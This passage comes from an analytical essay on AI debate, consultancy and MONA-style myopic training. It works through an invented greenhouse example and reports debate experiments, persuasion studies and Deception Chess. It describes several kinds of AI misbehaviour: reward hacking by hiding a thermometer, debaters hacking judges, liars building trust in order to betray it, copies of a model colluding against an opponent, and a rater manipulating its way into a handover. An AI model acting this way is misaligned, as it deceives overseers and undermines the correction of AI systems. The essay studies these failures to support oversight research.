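The models train by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, so they stay equally strong. Once they are trained, designers can use their opening answers without running a debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to experiments.

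A debate can settle questions that are far too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose one model claims that 700 of the 1,000 coins show heads, when 620 do. Its opponent asks for the count in each half. If the two counts add up to 700, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count for the next round. After at most ten rounds, they disagree about a single coin, which the judge looks at. Apart from that, she only has to add pairs of numbers. Irving and colleagues give the same argument for counting prime numbers.

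The judge is modeled as a function $H$ that returns yes or no. The three lines below show a judge who answers question $q$ without help, one who checks an argument $x$, and one who also hears an opponent's reply $y$.

$$H(q)\qquad\qquad \exists x\; H(q,x)\qquad\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

In the last case, the answer is yes only if there is an argument that no reply can refute. With perfect players and enough turns, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but no limit on time.

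For step ratings, the opponent limits what a persuasive explanation can achieve. If it may answer the explanation $e$ with a reply $e'$, and $J$ is the judge's score after hearing both, the approval becomes

$$r^{A}(s,a)=\max_{e}\,\min_{e'}\,J(s,a,e,e')$$

The table continues the invented greenhouse example.

| The grower's score | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
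| Before the debate | 6 | 4 | 3 | A |
| After the supporter's case | 7 | 8 | 9 | H |
| After the opponent's reply | 6 | 5 | −2 | A |
| After the supporter's answer | 6 | 9 | −2 | B |

The supporter of Plan H claims that the shed protects the thermometer from damp, but has no good answer when the opponent replies that nobody will know how hot the plants are. The opponent of Plan B warns about cold roots, but the supporter can explain that the soil warms up again by mid-morning.

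Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. An honest debater named the correct digit, a liar named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, accuracy reached only 74.4% and 59.7% respectively. Debaters arguing over a step should therefore probably state their position first. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues say debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

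### A debate for every action

Irving and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world needs one debate per action. In the comments on the MONA announcement by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader named Daniel sketched how this could work for an agent that uses a computer. The agent takes a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each. For each action, three models use 10,000 tokens to debate how good it is, with one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging. The judge's verdict is the agent's reward.

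At these lengths, rating an action by debate uses about a thousand times as much compute as taking it, so debating just one action in a thousand doubles the total. Rohin Shah recommended much larger steps of perhaps 100 such actions. A debate of the same length would then use ten times as much compute as the step, and debating one step in ten would double the total.

Daniel himself raised the objection that the agent might learn to please the judges with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. He wondered whether this would stop above some level of capability, or whether the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think.

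Shah replied that the agent in the sketch seemed fairly weak, so he did not see why it would hack the judge. He expected ordinary mistakes to do limited damage. If the rater approves a wrong click, she sees the history at the next step and can approve going back, so the agent may be inefficient but not useless. He also thought an agent this weak did not need debate, since a person or a language model could rate it directly. This is a good answer for mistakes that the next step can undo, but it does not cover a stronger agent whose bad steps keep looking good.

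Another commenter described a design for agents at or slightly above human level.

1. A person sees a problem, an intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the steps, argue until the person is convinced.
3. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and the debaters train to convince the judge.
4. An approval model learns scores derived from the judge, and these scores reward the agent. People continue to judge some debates as the models improve.

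A debater might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, which the rater would never have found herself. The rater should prefer several steps she can follow to one leap she can't, even if the leap is correct. This limits what training on her approval can achieve, but it is safer.

The commenter conceded that the design fails if the debaters can confuse the human rater badly enough, but considered it fairly safe for agents below superhuman level that use less than a million tokens of reasoning. Like Lindner, the commenter thought that a single step offers less opportunity to fool the rater than a weeks-long task. That is a good reason to prefer debates about steps over outcome rewards, but it doesn't show that debates improve on an unaided rater.

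The design has two other weaknesses. First, the commenter would let a debater defend an incorrect step on the grounds that it brings the agent closer to the final answer. A judge who accepts that argument could approve Plan H, because its supporter can truthfully promise excellent records. The second weakness comes from comparing steps in pairs. If the agent proposes moving the thermometer to either the shed or the cellar, neither debater gains by mentioning that the greenhouse will have no thermometer, because the flaw counts equally against both steps. Designers could avoid this by always including a harmless option, such as leaving everything where it is.

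### How much debates improve a judge's accuracy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. An agent that explains its own step is a consultant in this sense.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In one common task, the debaters have read a long story and the judge has not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate can beat consultancy on this task by revealing evidence from the story, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too.

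Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On the tasks without hidden text, weak judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but about as accurate with debate as when they answered alone. When models could choose which answer to defend, judges did slightly better with a consultant that had chosen correctly than with a debate, but much worse with one that had chosen wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with people, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

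Someone rating an agent's individual steps on a computer is probably more like the judge who hasn't read the story. She could in principle read the agent's whole history, but reading a million tokens to score one click is impractical. Debate should help her find the relevant part.

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps a weaker judge produce better reward labels. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and defends it. A critic may agree or disagree, and the judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The last column compares debate with consultancy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

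| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

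Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points. The team acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

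Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting incorrect solutions, which is what the grower needs for Plan H. One result hints that it could also help with Plan B. Opus 4.5 tended to reject solutions when it saw no arguments, and debate mainly led it to accept more of the correct ones. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. But the team didn't train any models on these labels, and rebuttals may matter more when an agent adapts to its critic.

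Other teams have trained the debaters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Arnesen and colleagues improved judge accuracy through self-play in 2024. In 2026 Wells and colleagues used a weaker language model as the judge and raised accuracy in mathematics, but their debaters also learned to hack the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also trains a strong model on the verdicts of a weak, frozen judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) These findings are compatible, since debate can make a judge harder to fool but still leave it open to hacking.

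The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points to a possible problem with Daniel's sketch. A trillion actions are far too many for people to judge, so a model would have to judge nearly all of them. If models gain less from debates than people do, experiments with human judges overstate what such a system would achieve.

### Chess players with lying advisers

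In all of these experiments, the judge decided whether an answer was right. Some chess players tested something closer to step ratings by having a weak player choose moves with help from stronger players, some of whom were lying.

In the first game of *Deception Chess*, played in 2023, a player named Alex faced a stronger computer. He had three advisers who were stronger than the computer, but only one was honest, and the other two wanted him to lose. They discussed each move in a group chat over about two and a half hours, and Alex won.

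He won without working out whom to trust, and afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was honest. He had judged the moves instead of the advisers, treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and avoided anything that looked risky. He said he could tell that his moves were better than those he would have found alone. MONA relies on this effect when it lets a rater approve steps she could not have thought of.

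Alex's caution made him miss a good move. The honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that led to an easily won endgame, but everyone distrusted it, and Alex played something else. The liars also helped him by accident. One of them argued against a move the honest adviser supported by inventing a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, and the worry turned out to be correct.

That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him, then betray him. He thought he could have done it if the computer had held out for another fifteen moves. The plan makes sense only for someone who cares about the whole game. An adviser whose reward for each move ignored all later moves would have no reason to build trust.

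The second game had a wider gap in skill. A beginner with three advisers rated around 1900 was running short of time when one of the liars told him to take a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The beginner took the rook, lost his queen on the next move, and was later checkmated. Afterwards he identified both liars correctly, with 90% confidence in the second. The player in the first game had misjudged his advisers and still won. Two games prove very little, but they suggest that a rater needs to understand the step more than she needs to know who is honest.

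In *AI debate*, one player wrote the arguments for both sides of two chess positions and asked readers to choose a move. In one position, three readers, one of them rated 2100, preferred the slightly weaker move. One of the three at first leaned toward the honest adviser but changed his mind because he couldn't verify the adviser's long sequence of moves, which made it seem deceptive.

In the other position, readers could question both advisers. One reader asked several careful questions and then chose the liar's move with 75% confidence. According to a chess engine, the move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The advisers answered only readers' questions and did not respond to each other. The organiser thought the right question to the honest adviser would have revealed the disagreement. In a proper debate, the opponent would have raised it without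 being asked.

### Arguments that nobody can check

The coin debate works because the honest model can count both halves and identify the wrong one. In an obfuscated argument, the honest model may detect that the conclusion is false but can't find the false part.

Suppose, for example, that a very large number is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that such a number has divisors without finding any of them. The dishonest model claims that the number is prime and splits this into two claims, that there are no divisors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest model knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, and the dishonest model doesn't need to know either. Each round narrows the range, and if the honest model guesses which half to challenge, it has a one in two chance of staying on the right track each time.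 After 20 rounds its chance is about one in a million. The judge then checks a single number, almost certainly finds that it isn't a divisor, and wrongly rules for the dishonest model.

An agent's step can have the same structure. Suppose the agent installs a new control program for the greenhouse and argues that each of the program's 100 parts is harmless. The opponent has good reason to distrust the whole program but can't tell which part is at fault. The grower checks the part the opponent points to, finds nothing wrong, and approves the step.

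To strengthen the honest side, the theoretical paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debate protocols in which the model arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computation. The result applies only to questions for which such a protocol exists.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability instead of finding the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, but gains little from a flaw that it can't locate itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as giving conditions under which debates that keep splitting a question remain sound.

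An invented calculation shows why such a method needs conditions. If the estimator thinks each of the 100 parts has a 99% chance of being harmless, and the parts are independent, the chance that the whole program is harmless is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

The grower can reject the program even though nobody has found a flaw. But if the estimate had been 99.9%, the result would have been about 90%. The verdict depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in estimates that neither side can check. The method therefore has to assume that a good argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the grower would have to reject good steps that depend on them.

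### Judges facing a very persuasive debater

An early research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether people could judge future AI debaters that were better than them at persuasion and deception. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI systems with some of the most persuasive people they could find.

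Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

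The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the team limited an AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

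This is a strong argument against using consultancy to help a human judge steps, because the judge's sense of who is honest may be very unreliable. It is weaker evidence against debate, because no opponent argued back in these conversations and the participants were giving opinions on policy, not judging whether something was true. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel the effect, or might just double the number of claims the judge can't check.

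The rules of a debate can help the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements, partly to make the judge harder to manipulate. They also wanted a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others go unrefuted. Under that rule, making more claims is riskier. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, a debater who makes 37 claims has an 85% chance of including at least one false claim, compared with 46% for one who makes 12. But the judge has to be able to confirm the flaw, and Irving and colleagues feared that people would still believe whichever argument had moved them most.

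### What the debaters gain from exposing Plan H

Training usually rewards a debater's opening statement according to a verdict that comes several turns later, whereas a MONA agent receives no credit for anything after its step. Within the debate, the debater is therefore an ordinary outcome-trained agent, with the judge's opinion as the outcome.

Multi-step hacks against the judge are therefore possible again. The supporter of Plan H could first get the grower to agree that instruments last longer in dry places, then remind her of this two turns later and propose the shed. Neither statement would achieve much alone. Hubinger had to make the adversary in his market-making proposal short-sighted for the same reason.

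Irving and colleagues describe a version that could help, though they proposed it for a slightly different purpose. A new pair of debaters speaks at each turn, and the judge decides which of the two statements was better. A debater at turn seven then has no reason to defend a lie from turn two. However, judging one statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole exchange, in which case the approval ceiling limits debaters too. Similarly, an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

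A debater's foresight is less dangerous than an agent's if the debater plans no further than the end of the debate. It can only write text, and the worst direct result is a wrong score for one step. To keep its planning that short, designers would have to reward it for that debate alone. If they rewarded it for all its verdicts over a long task, it could use easy debates to earn trust for an important one, as the liar in the chess game planned to do.

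A debater gains by exposing Plan H only if the grower, as judge, is deciding whether the step is good. Suppose the supporter receives the grower's score and the opponent receives its negative. If the supporter's story has raised Plan H to 9, an opponent who explains the problem brings it down to −2 and gains 11 points. A trader in a market on recorded reward had no such incentive to reveal the problem. If the grower instead asks how good the day's records will be, the honest answer is still 12, so explaining the problem gives her no reason to lower the score.

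Rewarding debaters by score also works better than declaring a winner. A losing debater who cares only about winning will try anything that might turn the debate around, including a risky lie. Irving and colleagues point out that scoring penalises such gambles when they lower the debater's expected score.

Successful training could gradually weaken the opponent, because once the agent stops proposing hacks, the opponent gets no practice in exposing them. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models become honest and lose the ability to point out lies, so the first to start lying again wins. Mixing the opening steps of known hacks in with the agent's own steps would keep the opponent in practice.

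### When the helpers are copies of the agent

Self-play uses one model for both debaters, and the cheapest choice is a copy of the agent. The commenter who proposed the detailed design thought this would make sense unless the copies colluded. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) mentions the same limitation in its simple debates, which treat the two sides as real opponents even though advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

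The zero-sum rule removes the reward for collusion between the debaters, because one loses whatever the other gains. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both for seeming honest, since they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. But the agent is a third party, and it gains from a high score. If $v$ is the judge's score for its step, the rewards are

$$\text{agent: } v\qquad \text{supporter: } v\qquad \text{opponent: } -v$$

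The rewards add up to $v$. If designers train one model on the total reward from all three roles, it earns most when the opponent deliberately loses. Designers can avoid this by crediting the words spoken in each role only with that role's reward.

Even then, the model uses the same parameters in every role, so it may still tend to defend its own steps when it plays the opponent. It may also have goals that none of these rewards created. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate through an unapproved channel. A judge who reads the whole debate might also miss signals between copies of the model, just as the monitor in the loan experiment missed the hidden nationality.

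Copies have an advantage over other opponents when debaters can see each other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces its output. Irving and colleagues suggest giving debaters this access, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The opponent might see from the activations that the agent moved the thermometer to switch off the cooling. But it would need an incentive to report this, and it would still have to convince the grower, who can't read activations.

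Designers could use the planted hacks to test for favouritism. They would show the opponent the same bad step several times, attributing it sometimes to its own copy and sometimes to an unrelated model, and compare how often it objects. A lower rate for its own copy would be a clear warning. Equal rates would be less informative, because a model that recognises the test could object every time and still let its copy's bad steps pass outside the test.

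## Raters that are learned or trained alongside the agent

Critics and debaters inform a rater but don't improve its judgment. A rater that never improves can still train an agent that surpasses it. In the comments on the MONA announcement, a reader asked how well the rating model would do if it chose the actions itself. A member of the team replied that in the loan experiment the agent and its rater started as the same model, and the agent still got better at the task. Some of the agent's reward came from the loan labels, though, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rater. Such improvement stops at the approval ceiling, which several proposals try to raise by training the rater too.

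If a learned rater's training data records how earlier steps turned out, information about outcomes enters its scores even though it never observes the outcome of the step it is rating. If the agent took those earlier steps, its own behaviour has also helped set the standard it is rated against.

### A learned rater in the camera gridworld

The camera experiment relied on a simulated expert that real designers would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead tried raters that learn from examples. Heath is an independent researcher whose preprint has not been peer reviewed, whereas Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in conference proceedings.

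His code can construct approval in five ways. It can use the expert's exact values, add noise to them, or distort them. It can also use a rater that learned from examples, with or without calibration. Calibration adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted event happens.

The learned rater consists of two simple classifiers. Given the time $t$, the state $s$ and the action $a$, one estimates the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack. The approval is the difference:

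$$r^{A}(t,s,a)=p_{\text{intended}}(t,s,a)-p_{\text{hack}}(t,s,a)$$

A move with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.4, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 would score −0.3.

Heath varied the number of examples, the calibration, the horizon and the length of training (768 to 3,072 steps). The table compares his best learned rater with figures from data DeepMind released. He did not repeat those longer runs.

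| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The zero in the last column is not evidence that the learned rater is safe, because hacking requires the agent to block the camera and then push two boxes into the hole, and this agent seldom managed to push in one. Its average return of −0.363 is not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering for all 50 moves of the longest possible episode. If a training step is one move, as is usual for this algorithm, the agent practised for about 30 full-length episodes, compared with about 20,000 in the original runs.

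Heath himself asks whether MONA kept the agent safe or the rater was too weak to teach it any coherent behaviour. Measuring how often ordinary training produces the hack after 1,536 steps would help answer this. If it never does, the absence of hacking with the learned rater is no evidence that MONA prevented it. Heath's code can run this test, but his main comparison uses the million-step figures. He also ran most configurations only once, so the best of them probably looks a little better than it is. Longer training could produce either competence or the hack.

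He also tried a horizon of 4, in which the agent adds up its approval over four moves instead of counting it once at the end, as in M-step myopia. Such an agent can gain by using its first move to raise the rating of its fourth, so it again has an incentive to set up a hack, though only over a short range.

The classifiers need examples of both intended and hacked behaviour. In a gridworld, a program can tell them apart, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody notices the hack. Designers of a real system would be able to train the second classifier only on hacks they already know about.

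### What final results teach a rater

Without labels for hacks, designers can still train a rater on whether each attempt succeeded. Many process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, learn this way from final answers. Let $z$ be 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and suppose that training adjusts the rater's score $f(s,a)$ to minimise the average of $(f(s,a)-z)^2$ over many recorded steps. The best possible score is then

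$$f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,a]$$

A rater trained on step labels generated from outcomes, such as those of *Math-Shepherd*, learns to predict the chance of success if the model that produced the attempts carries on after the step. It doesn't have to run a rollout, but its score contains the same information about outcomes that a rollout would give. This is why Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels, even though the rater doesn't see how the present solution ends.

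The harm depends on what counts as success. It is small in school mathematics, as with rollout labels. In the loan task, certain phrases would go with correct decisions because they hint at nationality. The rater would learn from the labels to reward these phrases, so it could pick up a hack even if the agent in training had written none of the summaries the rater learned from.

Human ratings can also depend on outcomes. In one version of Christiano's 2014 proposal, the overseer, Hugh, can rate past actions at any time, and the agent, Arthur, learns to predict those ratings. If Hugh waits to see how a step turned out, his rating reflects the outcome. Christiano argued that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, because it only predicts them. But he noted that the prediction depends on what Hugh does in the future, which depends on what Arthur does now. He thought the idea was promising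 but wouldn't have used it in a high-stakes situation.

### Refitting the rater to the improved agent

A rater trained on a weak agent's attempts undervalues steps that only a better agent could build on. Refitting the rater after each round of training could correct this. But if the rater learns from recorded reward, refitting has the same effect as repeatedly replacing the frozen model in rollouts, and after enough rounds MONA becomes ordinary outcome training again.

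Let $V_n(s)$ be the total recorded reward that the agent of round $n$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, and suppose the rater has learned this value exactly. MONA then produces the next agent:

$$\pi_{n+1}(s)=\arg\max_a\big(r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_n(s')]\big)$$

1. Theorem C.4 applies, with the current agent as the expert. The next agent therefore does at least as well in every state, so $V_{n+1}(s)\geq V_n(s)$.
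2. A task with finitely many states and actions allows only finitely many policies that pick one action in each state. Since the values never fall, they must stop rising after some round.
3. At that point $V_{n+1}=V_n$. Call this common value $V$. The new agent's value is what it gets from its chosen action plus what follows, so

$$V(s)=\max_a\big(r^{I}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)$$

4. This is Bellman's optimality condition. $V$ is therefore the highest recorded reward that any policy can collect.

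The procedure is policy iteration. Each agent in the series optimizes only one step ahead, but the last one behaves the way ordinary training is meant to make an agent behave.

In a task of fixed length, each round of training adds at least one step of foresight. The last action needs no foresight, so the first round gets it right. The second round rates the second-to-last action by the reward expected from an agent that now chooses the last action correctly, and each later round does the same for the action one step earlier. If the plan with the highest reward is a hack that begins ten steps before the last action, the agent will learn it by the eleventh round at the latest.

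In the invented greenhouse, two rounds are enough. The first agent cools at fixed hours, whatever the display shows.

| Round | What the rater expects the agent to do later | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cool at fixed hours | 6 | 5 | 5 | A |
| 2 | Switch off the cooling whenever the display stays cool | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |

In the first round, the agent has no reason to move the thermometer. But it also practises later steps, sometimes on days when the soil is cold or the thermometer happens to be in the shed. On those days it learns that switching off the cooling is rewarded immediately. Once refitted, the rater accounts for this behaviour and assigns a high value to the opening steps of both plans. An agent that never encountered those situations would learn the hack more slowly or not at all, so real training may take longer than in theory.

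The theorem behind MONA holds within each round, so no action earns credit for its later consequences or for making the next rater more generous. Results from one round can still affect ratings in the next without any scheming by the agent, because the designers themselves use those results to shape the ratings.

The same iteration would be harmless if the recorded reward were correct. If Heath's classifiers predicted how each episode ends, their difference would be the expected value of a corrected outcome reward that gives 1 for the intended result and −1 for the hack. Repeated refitting would then lead to the best intended behaviour. But designers who can label every hack after it happens could use the corrected reward in ordinary training and would hardly need MONA.

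### A weaker model that learns which advice works

A reader of the MONA announcement proposed a different way to let the rater learn. A weaker, trusted model makes the decisions, and a stronger, untrusted model advises it. Training rewards the stronger model only for advice the weaker one likes, regardless of the outcome, but the weaker model may learn from experience which ideas work. The proposer hoped this system would be as capable as outcome-trained agents but limited to ideas that a more human-like model can appreciate.

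The first reply was that the result depends on whether designers train the weaker model. If they train it to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer constrain it. The respondent called this "pretty fatal". If they leave it untrained, they probably lose some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, though the respondent was less sure of this. Another practical drawback was that only the smaller model could act as the agent, while MONA can train the most capable model available.

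The proposer answered that if the weaker model accepted everything, it would give every suggestion full marks, and the stronger model would respond with impressive-sounding nonsense. The weaker model must therefore keep telling good advice from bad. This is correct, but the proposal still fails, because a model that learns from results to predict which advice will succeed acts like the critic in ordinary reinforcement learning. It passes the outcome reward on to the stronger model, insofar as it can predict that reward. A later reply described the end state, in which the stronger model suggests exactly the actions that maximise reward and the weaker one carries them out.

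The proposer accepted this for a very capable weaker model trained only for reward, and suggested training it less than the stronger one. A simple calculation shows what this might achieve. Suppose the weaker model's rating mixes its original judgment $u$ with the recorded reward $R$ it has seen such steps bring:

$$\text{rating}=(1-w)\,u+w\,R$$

The weight $w$ grows from 0 to 1 as the weaker model learns from results. With the grower's unaided ratings as $u$, Plan A always scores 6, Plan B scores $4+6w$ and Plan H scores $3+9w$. All three score 6 when $w$ is 1/3. Training picks Plan A below that value and Plan H above it, so Plan B never wins. If the weaker model had initially rated Plan H at 1 instead of 3, Plan H would score $1+11w$, and Plan B would win for any $w$ between 1/3 and 3/5.

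A rater that already distrusts the hack strongly enough can therefore benefit from learning a little from results. But designers can't tell from the records when to stop, because the recorded reward keeps rising as training moves from Plan B to Plan H. One respondent thought light training of the rater was safer than heavy training, "but not a lot safer".

### Incremental steering

Another respondent, who had worked on MONA, compared the proposal with their own older idea, incremental steering, which applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model in training writes the next part of the reasoning, and a weaker model finishes the task. That part then receives the reward for the result. The model gains only by writing something the weaker model can use, so it has less reason to write in a code only it understands.

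The trusted-adviser proposal scores an idea by the weaker model's rating of it, while incremental steering scores it by how well the weaker model performs with it. The score in incremental steering therefore depends directly on real outcomes, which the agent has influenced through what it wrote. The method resembles the rollouts in the loan experiment, where the summaries steered a frozen decision-maker. The inventor of incremental steering thought that using real outcomes might be an advantage over MONA. However, the method would need more training data, and the agent might be able to manipulate the weaker model into completing a multi-step hack.

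The reader who had proposed the trusted adviser liked the idea but made a similar objection. The weaker model must reject bad subgoals very reliably, or the agent will use part of its reasoning to steer toward them. Once the agent works without the weaker model, it will follow the same subgoals itself.

### Enlarging the rater and the agent together

Christiano (2017) proposed raising the limit on the rater's ability by letting the agent help rate its successor. His slides on building reward functions for reinforcement learning set out the idea behind iterated amplification, in which an expert and the current agent work as a team to train the next agent.

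This looks like the refitted rater, since each new agent shapes the ratings of the next. But the refitted rater learns how much recorded reward the agent collects, whereas Christiano's team only has to reason about which decision is better. A perfect thermometer reading raises Plan H's score only if somebody on the team takes it as evidence.

The agent still influences the ratings through its advice. Suppose that in one round it persuades the grower that the shed protects the thermometer from damp. In the next round, a copy of this agent is her assistant and repeats the claim when she asks whether the move is harmless. Myopic training gave the agent no credit for this later effect, but the single-step hack that fooled her in one round is now part of the advice she gets when rating the next.

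Christiano's plan requires each rater to approve the switch to a more capable rater and to recognise a real improvement. A reader objected that the new rater might be a manipulator that had talked the old one into handing over. A manipulator would find it much easier to influence that one decision than every later one. The reader suggested asking an outside party to approve any change of rater, but conceded that a manipulator could fool several observers too.

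A commenter in another discussion raised a related problem with using each generation of AI to judge the next. No current model is fully aligned with what people want, and a model trained on its judgments would at best be as well aligned as its judge, and probably less so. If each generation caught only 95% of the problems its predecessor could, the tenth successor would catch about 60% of what the first judge could. A judge that works with several copies of itself and takes its time may also correct old mistakes, so these losses need not add up, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

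Recursive reward modeling trains agents to help a user evaluate other agents. According to *New safety research agenda*, this approach could extend from simple tasks to increasingly complex ones if evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it. The agents are meant to help people evaluate outcomes, but for MONA they would have to help people judge steps before anyone knows the outcome.

### Fresh judgments and old records

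Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with amplified oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI systems beyond their unaided ability, though they say that every oversight method proposed so far works only up to a point. They compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplified oversight widens the beam, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. A learned rater fits this combination if it imitates human ratings or is a language model that checks steps against written principles of good reasoning.

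A rater that learns only once, before the agent's training begins, has a different weakness. Gao and colleagues, whose work Heath cites, found that an agent trained against a learned reward model first improves and then gets worse, as measured by a more trustworthy standard, because it moves toward behaviour that the reward model overrates. Designers therefore have to update the rater with the agent's new steps, which gives the agent influence over the rater's training data. They can limit the damage by asking people to judge those steps instead of recording how much reward the steps brought.

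Consequences can also be useful training data if the agent did not help cause them. The table shows a rater learning from different sources how to score the three opening steps. The numbers are again invented, on the assumption that some growers elsewhere have chilled their soil but none has moved a thermometer.

| What the rater learned from | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
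| The grower's judgments of single steps | 6 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Her judgments, and other greenhouses' readings and bills | 6 | 10 | 3 | B |
| The agent's own readings and bills | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |
| The agent's own records, with plant inspections | 6 | 10 | −5 | B |

In the second row, the rater learns the value of chilled soil from real results. It has no results for a thermometer in a shed, so it keeps the grower's low score. But this protection is fragile. If another greenhouse once had a faulty thermometer that always read cool, its records show low bills and perfect temperatures, and the rater may learn to approve of whatever keeps a reading steady. The records also can't help with good steps that nobody has tried.

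The method in the last row lets the rater learn from the agent's own discoveries, but what it learns depends on the inspections. As with a panel that inspects the plants, training rewards the agent for hiding damage, and a rater refitted to those inspections will learn to reward that too. Surprise visits by someone who digs up a few roots would make the damage harder to hide.
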